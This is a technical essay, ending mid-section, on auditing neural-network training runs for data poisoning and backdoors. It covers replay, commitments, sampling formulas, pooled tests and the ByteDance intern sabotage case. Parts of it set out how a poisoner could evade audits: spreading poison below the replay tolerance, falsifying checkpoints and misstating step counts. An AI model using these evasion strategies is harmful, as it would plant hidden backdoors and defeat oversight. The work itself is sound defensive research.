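# Auditing Training Runs When Data Poisoning Is Spread Over Many Steps

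## What a training audit checks and who might cheat

A training audit checks how a neural network was trained. One party, the trainer, runs the training and declares the data and settings used. Another party, the auditor, examines the records of the run and judges whether the declaration is true. The auditor might be a regulator, a customer or a security team inside the trainer's own company. Auditors can seldom repeat a large run in full because it takes too much computation, so most proposals have them check a sample. It is hard to know what a sample can catch when somebody has slipped harmful data into the training in small portions over many steps.

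### How a run proceeds

A neural network turns an input into an output by way of a large set of numbers, its weights. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them little by little. The training program draws a batch, a small portion of the dataset, and measures how far the network's outputs for that batch lie from the correct ones. This measure is the loss. The program then shifts every weight slightly so as to reduce the loss, and one such update is a step. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, write the simplest version as

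W_i = W_{i−1} − η · ∇L(W_{i−1})

where W_i stands for the weights after step i, ∇L for the gradient of the average loss over the batch (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and η for the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move. Each step begins from the weights that the step before it left behind, so whatever a batch does to the weights carries over into the rest of the run.

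Most large runs use a more elaborate update. The optimizer, the part of the program that converts gradients into weight changes, keeps running averages of earlier gradients and uses them to smooth or rescale the next change. These averages make up the optimizer state. Two runs with the same weights and the same next batch will produce different weights if their optimizer states differ, so restarting a run partway through requires the state as well as the weights. A checkpoint is a saved copy of what a restart needs, and a segment is the set of steps between two consecutive checkpoints. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that developers of large models already save checkpoints routinely, so an audit can use those.

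*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020) describes poisoning as the insertion of specially crafted data into the training set to manipulate the resulting model. The attack may make the model worse, or it may plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. A backdoored model otherwise works as it should. Testing the finished model is a weak defence because the number of possible inputs is enormous, and a tester who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to find it. Berghoff notes that one generally can't tell from the final weights what happened during training. These two limits are why there is interest in checking the training process itself.

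### Replay, commitments and sparse verification

The basic tool is replay. The auditor loads the checkpoint at the start of a segment, feeds in the recorded batches in the recorded order with the recorded settings and random seeds, and compares the resulting weights with the next checkpoint that the trainer reported. Real hardware introduces small numerical differences even when everyone is honest, so the auditor needs a tolerance, the largest difference to attribute to noise. Choi and colleagues divide the distance between the replayed and reported weights by the average distance that the weights travelled over the segment in the two versions. A tight limit on this ratio leads the auditor to reject honest segments, while a loose one can let a small amount of poison go undetected.

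Replay also needs a record that the trainer can't rewrite after hearing which segment the auditor wants to see. A commitment prevents such rewriting. Berghoff builds one from hash functions, which reduce any file to a short fingerprint that no other file can feasibly be made to match. The trainer fingerprints each piece of the record, combines the fingerprints and fingerprints the combinations, repeating this up a tree until a single root value remains, which the trainer signs. The record covers the design of the network, the training procedure and a fingerprint of every data item. For each checkpoint, it also includes the number of steps so far, the weights, the list of items that the next steps use and any other state needed to restart training.

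With a tree of this kind, the trainer can show that one piece belongs to the signed record by handing over that piece and the neighbouring fingerprints on the way up to the root. A binary tree with 4,096 pieces requires twelve such fingerprints. The auditor can therefore check a single segment without receiving the whole dataset, and the trainer keeps most of its data private.

Checking signatures and fingerprints takes very little computation, but replaying every segment repeats all the calculations of the original training. Several machines can share the work, because each segment starts from its own checkpoint, but this shortens the audit without reducing the total computation. Choi and colleagues write that a government that re-executed every run would have to spend as much on computing for audits as all AI developers combined. Berghoff acknowledges that the final run may be only a small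 part of the computation that goes into developing a model, but still considers full repetition unacceptable or infeasible for many auditors.

The alternative is sparse verification, in which the auditor replays only a fraction of the segments, called the audit rate. The cost of replay falls in proportion to this rate. However, Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a check that costs much less than training is nearly certain to miss a false record that differs from the truth in only a few data points. They concentrate on trainers who misreport a substantial share of the data, which leaves out poisoners who need only a few examples.

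Early proposals for sparse verification had different purposes. Berghoff, who worked at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, published the partial scheme in May 2020 to address poisoning. Jia and colleagues proposed Proof-of-Learning in 2021 so that the owner of a stolen or leaked model could prove having trained it, and so that a firm distributing training across many machines could check the results. In their protocol, the trainer hands over the sequence of batches and intermediate weights from the random start to the final model, and the verifier recomputes whichever steps it chooses. The protocol guards against an opponent who tries to fake this sequence with less computation than honest training takes. Jia and colleagues argue that working backwards from the final weights takes at least as much computation as training forwards. A poisoner, however, does the full computation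 and wants to hide what went into it. Choi and colleagues, who adapted the protocol to check which data a trainer used, make the same distinction. They also report that later researchers found weaknesses in the original scheme even for its own purpose.

### Undeclared and declared poison

Whether replay can find poison depends on where the poison entered. Suppose a manufacturer trains a model to sort customers' complaints into dangerous faults and harmless ones. The run has 1,000 steps, each with a batch of 100 complaints, and the program saves a checkpoint every ten steps, which divides the run into 100 segments. An employee wants the model to label any complaint about one kettle "harmless", and we assume that 50 falsely labelled examples among the 100,000 are enough. The kettle's name is the trigger, and the model performs normally on every other product.

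In one version of the story, the employee swaps the 50 examples into the batches during training, and the log still lists the complaints they replaced. This is undeclared poison. Replay can expose it, because an auditor who replays a contaminated segment trains on the complaints in the log and gets weights that differ from the reported ones. The auditor has to pick a segment in which a swap took place, and the difference has to exceed the tolerance. Replaying a later, clean segment does not reveal the poison, because the replay starts from the reported checkpoint, which already includes the poison's effect.

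In the other version, declared poison, the employee plants the same 50 examples in the dataset before training begins. The log lists them, the commitment covers them, and an honest replay trains on them and reproduces the backdoor. The auditor could replay all 100 segments, using as much compute as the original training, and every one would pass. Berghoff says his scheme can show that the trainer used the recorded data, but not that the data are clean. Only inspecting the data or the finished model can help, and in 2020 Berghoff did not consider the available detection methods reliable against sophisticated attacks.

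The commitment is still useful here. Without one, an inspector might examine a clean dataset that no model was trained on. Replay ties the inspected data to the model, so replay and data inspection mostly complement each other.

A trainer may try to hide undeclared poisoned data by later constructing an innocent-looking dataset that would produce the same weights under honest training, and declaring that instead. Choi and colleagues treat this as a separate danger and address it by fixing the initial weights and the order of the data with a rule that the trainer cannot adjust later. Without such a rule, a successful replay is weaker evidence that the trainer used the declared data.

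Altered software also belongs in the same category as undeclared poison. If the employee changes the program that loads the data but leaves the data files alone, an auditor who replays the run with the declared program will see the same sort of mismatch.

### What the attacker chooses

How hard the poison is to find depends on how many training steps are contaminated, how much poison each contains, when they occur, and how much the attacker knows about the audit rule.

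Spreading a fixed number of poisoned examples over more steps leaves more traces for an auditor to find but makes each one fainter. If the employee puts all 50 undeclared examples into a single batch, only one segment in 100 is false, and an auditor who replays ten segments at random has a one-in-ten chance of picking it. But half of that batch is poison, so the mismatch will probably be obvious to anyone who checks that segment. If the employee instead puts one example into every twentieth step, 50 of the 100 segments are false, and ten random picks will almost certainly include several of them. However, each of those segments contains only one false example among a thousand, and the resulting difference in the weights may be no larger than the noise the auditor has agreed to ignore. Most of the later discussion of sampling and statistics depends on which of these two effects is stronger.

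Berghoff points out that a dishonest trainer can also misstate how many steps a segment contained. The record may show an ordinary number of steps for a segment that actually included many more, all of them on poisoned data. The total dose can then be massive even if only one segment is false.

Timing means where the contaminated steps fall in the run. It could matter because networks partly forget earlier training data. Choi and colleagues observed that language models' extra familiarity with a stretch of training data peaks at the checkpoint right after it and then declines. They observed this with ordinary text, and whether a backdoor fades in the same way needs to be tested.

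An attacker who knows in advance which segments the auditor will replay can put the poison elsewhere without risk, so the auditor has to choose segments unpredictably, and only after the trainer has committed to the record. Attackers may still know the audit rate and the tolerance and plan around both. They may also know that the auditor favours segments in which the weights moved unusually far, a refinement Berghoff considers for finding hidden extra steps. He notes that an attacker could counter this by falsifying neighbouring checkpoints so that the change looks even. If that works, the auditor has to sample segments blindly again, which can leave a poor chance of catching the attacker. In Berghoff's example, with 2,500 segments, 50 of them checked and five falsified, the attacker escapes about nine times in ten.

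How much such odds matter depends on how much risk the attacker will accept. Choi and colleagues assume a trainer who will lie about the data only when the lie is very likely to go unnoticed. They call this a covert adversary, a term from cryptography. An audit can succeed against such an opponent without catching anybody, if the chance of detection and the penalty together outweigh what the opponent would gain by cheating. A company with contracts, licences and a reputation to lose might well reason this way. The assumption is less safe for an employee with a grudge who doesn't expect anyone to check, or for an attacker who would accept being exposed later in exchange for one working backdoor. Choi and colleagues' formal goal is stricter than deterrence. The auditor should, with high probability, reject false records from any adversary with feasible computing power. They describe their tools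 as heuristics that do not yet provably meet this goal.

### An insider at ByteDance

The cheater could be an insider rather than the company itself. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for interfering with the training of a model (Chen, *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*, South China Morning Post). The intern had worked on the commercialisation technology team, which develops advertising technology. Posts on Chinese social media claimed that the incident involved a cluster of more than 8,000 graphics processors and caused losses in the tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these claims exaggerated and said that its commercial projects, online operations and large language models were unharmed. The headline of Rogelberg (2024), *The company that owns TikTok just fired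 an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, gives a figure of $10 million, but the article attributes it to similar posts.

TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports that ByteDance then sued the intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology, alleging that the intern had tampered with code in June and July 2024 out of dissatisfaction with how resources were allocated. According to 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reading of the ruling, the court awarded ByteDance 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, and the intern lost all their wages. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *被字节开除员工估值2亿美元，“被投毒方陈述”流出* (2026).

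The details remain in dispute. The former intern admits to stopping or stalling a colleague's programs and describes about five manual interventions over about ten days. Three named former participants vouch for a document alleging four months of intermittent faults in two projects. They say the team could not tell whether the hardware, data, settings or code was at fault, and only by chance found altered data-loading software on one machine. Neither ByteDance nor the former intern had responded to the new allegations when 虎嗅网 published its article.

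None of these reports establishes that anyone planted poisoned data or a backdoor, and merely stopping a program leaves no false segment for an auditor to replay. The alleged changes to the data-loading software are more relevant. If the former colleagues are right, those changes, like undeclared poison, were missing from any record of data and settings, and for months the team mistook their effects for ordinary technical trouble. A replay on a clean machine might have distinguished interference from ordinary faults, assuming that the team had kept checkpoints and that the changes moved the weights by more than the noise.

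## What random sampling can guarantee

Suppose a run has K segments, m of which are contaminated, and the auditor replays q segments chosen at random. Assume for now that replaying a contaminated segment always exposes the contamination. The audit then fails only if all q segments are clean.

### The chance of choosing a contaminated segment

Write C(a, b) for the number of different sets of b items that one can take from a items. The auditor can choose C(K, q) different samples, and C(K − m, q) of these contain only clean segments. If every sample is equally likely, the chance of including at least one contaminated segment is

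P = 1 − C(K − m, q) / C(K, q)

*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) applies this formula to single steps to audit firms that fine-tune a language model (train an existing model further) for a client. With 200 steps and a sample of ten, the chance of sampling at least one false step is 5% if one step is false, 23% if five are false and 41% if ten are false.

A simpler version is good enough for most purposes. Fix the auditor's sample and consider the contaminated segments one by one. The first lies outside the sample with probability 1 − q/K. The second does so with a slightly lower probability, (K − q − 1)/(K − 1), because the first already occupies one of the places outside. When K is large the difference hardly matters, so

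P ≈ 1 − (1 − q/K)^m

This becomes exact if the auditor replays each segment independently with probability q/K. The number of replays then varies from one audit to the next.

If an auditor replays 50 randomly chosen segments from a run of 1,000, the audit rate is 5%, and the auditor has a 5% chance of finding a single contaminated segment. With ten contaminated segments, the exact chance of finding at least one is 40.3%, and the approximation gives 40.1%. With 50, the figures are 92.8% and 92.3%. Where the attacker put the poison doesn't affect these chances, because all the randomness comes from the auditor's choice of segments.

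The auditor can use the same arithmetic to interpret a clean result. A run with 57 or more contaminated segments would fail this audit at least 95% of the time, so 50 passes are good evidence against contamination on that scale. They are poor evidence against ten contaminated segments, because a run with that many would pass more often than not.

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, compared predictions of this kind with measured results. They trained small networks and simulated a cheat who skipped part of the training and submitted a false record of that part. The auditor replayed ten segments of 50 steps each. When the cheat had skipped 10%, 30% or 50% of the run, the formula predicted that at most 35%, 3% and 0.1% of the false runs would pass. Across three types of network, the measured rates were 31–49%, 2–4% and zero. The worst case was an image classifier with a tenth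 of the run missing, where 22 of 45 false runs passed. In 21 of them, the auditor had unusually bad luck and chose no false segments. In the other, the auditor chose a partly false segment, but its error was within the tolerance.

### When a check can miss

That last case shows why the formula needs another term. Let β be the detection power, the probability that a check flags a contaminated segment once the auditor has chosen it. The audit now flags any given contaminated segment with probability βq/K, and the chance of at least one flag becomes

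P ≈ 1 − (1 − βq/K)^m

The table gives the results for the run of 1,000 segments. The last two columns show how many segments the auditor would have to replay for a 95% chance of a flag.

| Contaminated segments | Chance of a flag with 50 replays, β = 1 | The same, β = 0.2 | Replays for a 95% chance, β = 1 | The same, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 950 | out of reach |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 258 | out of reach |
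| 50 | 92% | 39% | 57 | about 290 |

"Out of reach" means that even a full replay falls short. If each check has a one-in-five chance of detecting poison in a contaminated segment, replaying all 1,000 segments finds poison 20% of the time when one segment is contaminated and 89% of the time when ten are.

When βq/K is small, the chance of discovery depends almost entirely on the product βm, so fifty poisoned segments at a detection power of 0.2 give nearly the same chance as ten at a power of 1. Spreading the poison raises m, which can only make discovery more likely if every check is reliable. Spreading therefore helps the attacker only if it lowers β enough to offset the larger m. An attacker who puts all the poison into one segment, where it is obvious, faces a 5% chance of discovery. To lower that chance by spreading the same poison over 50 segments, the attacker must get β below about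 0.02.

Whether that is possible depends on how β changes as the dose in each segment shrinks. If β fell in proportion to the dose, spreading would make almost no difference. But a check with a fixed tolerance will probably flag nearly every contaminated segment while the deviation is well above the tolerance, and very few once it is well below. Spreading the poison a little therefore makes an attacker more likely to be caught, but spreading it far enough may let them escape detection altogether.

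The formula also assumes that the checks succeed or fail independently, which may be optimistic. Suppose β is 0.2 because the auditor thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the tolerance is tight enough to reveal this kind of poison. Then either every contaminated segment is visible or none is. With 50 contaminated segments, the chance of discovery is one-fifth of 93%, or about 19%, instead of the 39% the formula gives. More replays can't raise it above 20%.

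At the other extreme, if only one segment is contaminated, the chance of finding it by random sampling is at most the fraction of the run replayed. Nguyen and colleagues put this chance at 1.5–12% for their own runs, and they say an attacker might use one segment to plant a backdoor, for example.

### Spot checks on stored files

The same calculation appears in earlier work on remote storage. A client leaves a file with a server it doesn't trust and wants to check, without downloading the file, that the server still has it. *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, 2007) proposes that the client ask for proofs about randomly chosen blocks. A longer version of that work, *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, gives the example of a 10,000-block file in which the server has corrupted 1% of the blocks. Checking 460 random blocks reveals the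 corruption with a probability above 99%.

Sampling suits storage because the number of checks hardly depends on the size of the file. A file of a million blocks with 1% corrupted still needs only about 460. Training runs benefit less. In a run of 1,000 segments with ten contaminated, the auditor must replay 368 segments for a 99% chance of finding a contaminated one, which is more than a third of the original computation. In a run of 100,000 segments, about 460 replays would again be enough if 1% of the segments were contaminated, but that is 1,000 segments, and a poisoner may not need so many. If only ten are contaminated, an auditor who replays 460 segments has less than a 5% chance of finding one.

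Storage auditors have the same difficulty with small corruptions, and Ateniese and colleagues say that spot checks alone do not give satisfactory guarantees when the server has lost only a block or so. Their remedy is an error-correcting code. The client adds redundant blocks, computed from the original ones, so that it can rebuild a limited number of missing blocks. It shuffles and encrypts the redundant blocks to hide which blocks protect one another. A server that corrupts a few blocks then does no lasting damage, and one that corrupts enough to cause damage will probably fail the spot check. An attack succeeds only if it does damage and also escapes notice:

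P(attack) = P(damage) × (1 − P(detection))

With reasonable settings, they estimate that the code lowers this probability from about one in a hundred to one in ten billion.

Training has no obvious counterpart to the code. An auditor can't rebuild the clean version of a contaminated segment from its neighbours, because every later step started from the altered weights. Repairing the run means retraining from the last good checkpoint. Storage checks also benefit from a β close to 1, because a block either matches its fingerprint or doesn't.

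### Drawing the sample after the trainer commits

These probabilities hold only if the trainer can neither predict the draw nor change the record after it, so the trainer usually finishes training and commits to the whole record before the draw. A simple option is for the auditor to supply the randomness. In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024), the verifier uses its own secret to draw training stages uniformly at random, announces them, and checks the weights the trainer hands over against fingerprints posted earlier. This works if the secret stays secret, which is harder to ensure when the auditor is a security team inside the trainer's company and the suspect is a colleague who might see the plan. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the auditor chose at random.

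A public source avoids both problems. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for checking outsourced training, combines the trainer's commitments with a random value published only after the trainer has posted them. Xia and colleagues design their draw around a randomness beacon, a service that publishes a fresh unpredictable number at regular intervals. The auditor acknowledges the sealed record and takes the first number published afterwards, and anyone can later repeat the calculation to confirm which steps it selected. They also require that the trainer be unable to prepare several sealed records and pick one after seeing the number. Their prototype used local randomness drawn after sealing instead of a beacon.

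That condition matters because a trainer who could repeat the draw at will could eventually get a sample with no contaminated segments. If 50 of the 1,000 segments are contaminated, a sample of 50 misses all of them about 7% of the time, so this would take about 14 attempts on average. A draw that depends only on the contents of the record is risky for the same reason, because the trainer controls those contents and could change them to get a new draw.

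*Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a different timing, with a commitment and a draw for each update in turn. A hash whose input includes the update's committed record gives a number between 0 and 1, and a second party replays the update if that number is at or below a fixed checking probability. Under such a rule, one draw need not reveal anything about later ones. By contrast, Nguyen and colleagues point out that when a fixed number of draws is revealed epoch by epoch, the trainer can work out when the checking is over.

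The segments in the record must also form one continuous run that ends at the delivered model. Otherwise a trainer could commit to the segments of an honest run and deliver a model from a different run, and every replay would pass. Ruling this out only requires comparing fingerprints, so the auditor can check all 1,000 segments. The end of each segment must match the start of the next, and the end of the last must match the delivered model. Nguyen and colleagues leave this check to a future version. Su and colleagues build it in by having the trainer commit to a single ordered sequence of checkpoints, so the end of one interval is always the start of the next.

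### Which segments to choose

A uniform draw gives every segment the same chance of selection. It ignores anything suspicious in the record, but no other rule that ignores the record offers a better guarantee against an attacker who knows the rule. For any way of choosing q of the K segments, the chance of missing the poison, averaged over all possible placements of m contaminated segments, is C(K − m, q)/C(K, q). The uniform draw has this same chance of missing for every placement. A rule that does better against some placements must therefore do worse against others, and the attacker can choose one of those.

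Checking segments at fixed intervals, such as every twentieth one, is easy to administer and covers the run evenly, but an attacker who knows the starting point can avoid every check. A random starting point restores the 5% chance of finding a single contaminated segment. However, if the contaminated segments also lie 20 apart, the auditor checks either all of them or none, so the chance of discovery stays at 5% even when there are 50.

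A better way to cover the run evenly is stratified sampling, which divides it into 50 blocks of 20 consecutive segments and draws one at random from each. If the 50 contaminated segments lie one to a block, the chance of finding at least one is 92.3%, compared with 92.8% for the uniform draw. Stratified sampling does better when the poison is concentrated. If 20 contaminated segments fill one block, the auditor is certain to find one, while the uniform draw would miss them all about a third of the time.

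Auditors can also form strata from warning signs. Xia and colleagues rank steps by how sharply the reported loss changed and how unusual the size of the weight update was. They draw 80% of the checks from the top 15% of the ranking and the rest from the remaining steps. They tested the ranking on 200-step runs of a language model with seven billion weights, each with five false steps. When the false steps used four times the declared learning rate, three of the five landed in the top 15% in every run. The auditor then needed 19 samples for a 90% chance of selecting a false step, compared with 74 under uniform sampling. When the trainer had skipped updates, none of the five landed in the top 15% in two runs, and one did in the third. The auditor needed 92 samples in the first two runs, more than under uniform sampling, and 33 in the third.

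Xia and colleagues also timed complete audits on a smaller model. The ranking cut the median time by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered learning rates, but raised it by 38% in a test with skipped updates. They set the sample sizes knowing which steps were false, and a real auditor would not know this.

In the run of 1,000 segments, the same rule would put 40 of the 50 replays among the 150 most suspicious segments. The chance of choosing at least one of ten contaminated segments rises from 40% to 87% if six of them are in that group, but falls to 10% if none are. Small doses of poison may well leave them all outside the group, since a batch with one false example in a hundred need not produce an unusual loss or update. The trainer also supplies the figures for the ranking and could smooth them, although replaying the segment concerned can expose a false figure.

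In Proof-of-Learning, Jia and colleagues had the verifier check only the largest updates of each epoch, up to a fixed number. They reasoned that valid updates tend to be small, and that the errors of someone faking a record with little computation would be easiest to see in the large ones. This may work against a forger who tries to jump to a stolen model's weights. But a poisoner who trains normally on slightly altered data doesn't need large updates, and because the rule doesn't select segments at random, those outside the top group are never checked.

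In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) call a subset of updates representative if it contains at least one invalid update whenever the run does. An update is invalid when replay differs from the report by more than the tolerance. If every update in a representative subset passes, no update in the run is invalid, so the verifier doesn't need to check the rest. They found that the largest updates do not form such a subset, and that an adversary who knows the selection rule can steer the verifier away from invalid updates.

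Fang and colleagues leave open how to find a representative subset. They expect that a successful rule would have to consider how updates relate to one another, instead of judging each by its size. Replaying separate segments has a more basic problem, because a contaminated segment doesn't cause its neighbours to fail. If the auditor chooses any 999 of the 1,000 segments in advance, the attacker can contaminate the one left out. In hindsight a representative subset always exists, since a single contaminated segment is enough, but the auditor has to choose without knowing which segment that is. Random sampling doesn't provide the certainty that Fang and colleagues' definition requires, but the probability of missing the poison is known.

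### False rejections add up

So far a larger sample has only helped the auditor. It also gives an honest trainer more chances to fail. If a check flags an honest segment with probability α, and the errors are independent, the chance that an honest run receives at least one flag in q checks is

1 − (1 − α)^q

If each replay has a false-alarm rate α of 0.1%, 50 replays will produce at least one false alarm in about 5% of honest runs. With an α of 1%, that rises to about 39%. Replaying all 1,000 segments at an α of 0.1% would produce at least one false alarm in 63% of honest runs.

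Su and colleagues measured such error rates. Their scheme compares gradients rather than weights and allows for differences between types of graphics processor. They set limits using the first 100 steps of honest training and tested them on the next 3,000. The worst setting wrongly rejected 0.433% of honest steps, so a sample of 50 from those 3,000 would include at least one wrong rejection about 20% of the time. In practice they triple the limits, which removes most of the errors. But when they applied limits set on one dataset to another, one combination still rejected 1.1% of honest intervals, enough to fail more than 40% of honest runs in an audit of 50 intervals.

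Low rates are also hard to establish. Even if a test of 1,000 honest intervals produces no rejections, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%, which would cause a false alarm in about 14% of audits with 50 checks.

The errors are also not always independent, because one poorly set tolerance can affect every run that the auditor compares with it. In Nguyen and colleagues' main experiment, the replay check wrongly rejected about 3% of honest runs of the image classifier. The verifier set each tolerance using a reference run. Three of the errors occurred with medium-sized networks, and they disappeared when Nguyen and colleagues trained new reference runs for those networks.

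If replay reproduces the training bit for bit, α is zero and the auditor can replay as many segments as the budget allows. Otherwise, an auditor who wants to keep false alarms at 5% of honest runs must reduce α to 0.1% for 50 checks and to 0.01% for 500. Loosening the tolerance lowers α, but it also lowers β, which offsets some of the benefit of the larger sample.

Faint poison makes this conflict worse. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 segments are contaminated, β is 0.2 and α is 1%. An audit of 50 segments produces at least one flag in about 63% of such runs and 39% of honest ones, so a single flag is only weak evidence of poisoning. The auditor could replay the flagged segment on another machine, or add up the differences from all 50 checks before deciding.

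## Why small deviations escape single checks, and how pooling finds them

An auditor who judges each replay separately loses information. Fifty small differences in the same direction count as 50 passes, and so do 50 differences that scatter around zero. In a pooled test, the auditor adds the differences together before judging them, which can reveal a consistent bias too weak to show in any one of them.

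### How spreading defeats the tolerance

A simple model illustrates this, using invented numbers rather than results from the literature. A run has T steps, and an attacker uses undeclared poison to move the weights a total distance D in some direction, split equally among m steps. The auditor replays single steps and measures the difference between the reported and replayed weights in that direction. This difference is noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ on an honest step, and D/m plus noise on a contaminated step. The auditor flags a step if the difference exceeds the tolerance δ.

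Suppose a run has T = 10,000 steps, the attacker shifts the weights by D = 1,000 in total, the noise has standard deviation σ = 1, and the tolerance is δ = 4. If the attacker uses 100 steps, each one shifts the weights by 10, and a replay flags nearly every contaminated step it reaches. With 250 steps, each shift equals the tolerance, so whether a step passes depends on the noise. If the attacker contaminates every step, each shift is only 0.1, and a check flags a contaminated step about five times in 100,000, compared with three times in 100,000 for an honest step. Even a replay of all 10,000 steps would raise at least one flag in 38% of poisoned runs and 27% of honest ones, so a flag would be almost no evidence of poisoning.

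The table shows what happens when the auditor replays 400 steps chosen at random. Both methods wrongly reject 1.3% of honest runs.

| Contaminated steps | Shift in each | Poisoned runs rejected, single checks | Poisoned runs rejected, pooled test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 100 | 34% | 34% |
| 100 | 10 | 98% | 42% |
| 250 | 4 | 99% | 42% |
| 500 | 2 | 37% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 6% | 41% |
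| 10,000 | 0.1 | 2% | 41% |

Against single checks, an attacker does best by concentrating the poison in very few steps or spreading it over very many. Wide spreading works because the chance of detecting a contaminated step when it is checked falls much faster than the number of contaminated steps rises. That chance is 50% with 250 contaminated steps, 2.3% with 500 and 0.14% with 1,000.

### Adding up the differences

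The pooled test adds the differences from q checked steps. If all T steps are contaminated, each difference contributes D/T on average, so the expected sum is qD/T. The noise partly cancels, because some errors are positive and others negative, and the standard deviation of the sum is only σ√q. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

(qD/T) / (σ√q) = D√q / (Tσ)

With 400 checks, the expected sum is 40 and the noise is 20, a ratio of 2. An honest run occasionally produces a sum that large, so the test in the table catches only 41% of the poisoned runs. With 2,500 checks, the expected sum is 250 and the noise is 50, a ratio of 5. At the same rate of false rejections, the pooled test catches more than 99% of runs in which every step is contaminated.

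If the attacker contaminates fewer steps, the expected sum stays the same, because the sample includes fewer contaminated steps but each has a larger shift. Pooling therefore removes most of the benefit of spreading. It can't help when the contaminated steps are so few that the sample probably misses them all. Both tests use the same replays, so an auditor can run both with very little extra computation, though each adds some false rejections.

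The formula also limits how much an attacker can hide from an auditor who replays everything. With q = T, the ratio becomes D/(σ√T). To keep it below some value c, the attacker must keep the total shift below

D = cσ√T

For c = 2, the limit on the hidden total is 200 in a run of 10,000 steps and 2,000 in a run of a million. The attacker can hide only ten times as much in a run 100 times as long, and has to reduce the shift in each step from 0.02 to 0.002. If the auditor relied on single checks, the attacker could repeat the same small shift at every step, and the hidden total would grow in proportion to the length of the run.

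If an auditor checks a constant fraction a of the steps, the largest shift an attacker can hide is cσ√(T/a), which still grows with the square root of T. Checking 4% of the steps lets an attacker hide five times as much as full replay would. If the auditor instead checks a fixed number of steps q, the limit is cσT/√q, which grows faster, in proportion to T. With 400 replays, an attacker can hide a shift of 1,000 in the shorter run and 100,000 in the longer one.

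### The same law for hidden messages

Researchers in steganography, the hiding of messages inside innocent-looking files, found a similar limit. In *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, Ker considers a suspect who splits a secret message among many pictures on a computer. An investigator's detector estimates how full of hidden data each picture is. The estimates are noisy, so testing every picture separately would flag many pictures even on an innocent person's computer. The investigator has to combine the estimates into one verdict on the whole collection.

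Ker analyses several ways of doing this. The investigator can count the positive estimates. A large estimate then counts no more than a small one, so the suspect should pack the message into as few pictures as possible. If the investigator averages the estimates instead, spreading the message makes no difference, as in the model above. A likelihood-ratio test compares how well the estimates fit two explanations, one with hidden data and one without. Against this test, the suspect should concentrate a large message but spread a very small one over every picture. If very large errors in the estimates are rare enough, the total message that stays hidden from any of these tests grows only as the square root of the number of pictures.

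Ker tested the theory on 14,000 photographs. Detection was poor when the message took up 1% of the total capacity of ten pictures, 0.3% for 100 pictures, or 0.1% for 1,000, but adding more pictures improved it rapidly. These three borderline cases fit the law well, because the fraction of capacity times the square root of the number of pictures is about 0.03 in each.

Later experiments support the square root law for single images of different sizes. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) tested three hiding methods against four detection methods and reports close agreement with square-root growth. But the law isn't universal, and *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) points to models in which the hidden message can grow in proportion to the material that carries it. *The square root law of steganography* (Ker, 2017) treats square-root growth as a rule of thumb for imperfect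 hiding methods and linear growth as the rule for perfect ones.

A perfect hiding method leaves files statistically indistinguishable from innocent ones, so an investigator gains nothing by pooling them. Poisoning in the replay model can't be hidden this well, because a steady shift in a known direction always changes the average difference. Real poisoning might come closer if it can do harm without pushing the weights steadily in any single direction.

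### When the noise does not cancel

Pooling works only if the noise averages to zero. Suppose the auditor's graphics processors round numbers slightly differently from the trainer's, and this moves every replay by 0.1 in the direction of interest. On all 10,000 steps, the differences then look exactly like those from the attack, and adding more checks makes the auditor more confident in a false accusation.

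Ker found that bias in the detector was a practical problem. The detector's average error on the main set of photographs was only 0.00018, but errors of 0.005 or more were common for some other kinds of image and caused large numbers of false alarms in the pooled tests. Ker suggests calibrating the detector on the right kind of image, or subtracting the largest plausible bias and accepting that small messages will go undetected. A likelihood-ratio test that allows for an unknown bias could still find hidden data concentrated in a few pictures, but not data spread evenly over all of them.

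The replay auditor can likewise measure the bias on honest runs and subtract it. If an uncertainty of b per step remains, an attacker can hide a total shift of about bT over T steps, which grows in proportion to the length of the run. With b = 0.01, the attacker can hide a shift of about 100 over 10,000 steps, less than noise alone would hide from a full replay. Over a million steps, the hidden shift can reach about 10,000, five times the limit set by noise. For long runs, an auditor may therefore gain more from better calibration than from more replays.

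The errors also have to be independent. If every pair of the 2,500 differences has a correlation of 1%, the noise in their sum is about five times as large, and the ratio falls from 5 to about 1. Checks that share a machine or a software version could have correlated errors. Repeating some replays on different hardware would help reveal the correlation.

Rare but very large errors make averaging less effective. The errors of Ker's detector fitted a distribution with such heavy tails that its variance was infinite. By his formula, the size of the message that averaging misses would then grow roughly as the 0.62 power of the number of pictures, instead of the 0.5 power. Counting positive estimates keeps the growth at the 0.5 power, because an enormous error counts no more than a small one.

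Replay noise may also vary from step to step. Fang and colleagues point out that the original Proof-of-Learning scheme used a fixed tolerance, on the assumption that errors had the same distribution throughout training. They call this an oversimplification and let the tolerance vary with the weights and settings. They prove that, for any chosen share of honest updates, each step has a smallest tolerance that accepts that share, but how to find it remains an open problem. An auditor who pools the checks should at least divide each difference by the noise expected at that step, or a few noisy steps will dominate the sum.

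### An unknown direction

The model also assumes that the auditor knows the direction of the poison, which is a large advantage. A network may have millions or billions of weights, and the auditor usually doesn't know which combination an attacker wants to change.

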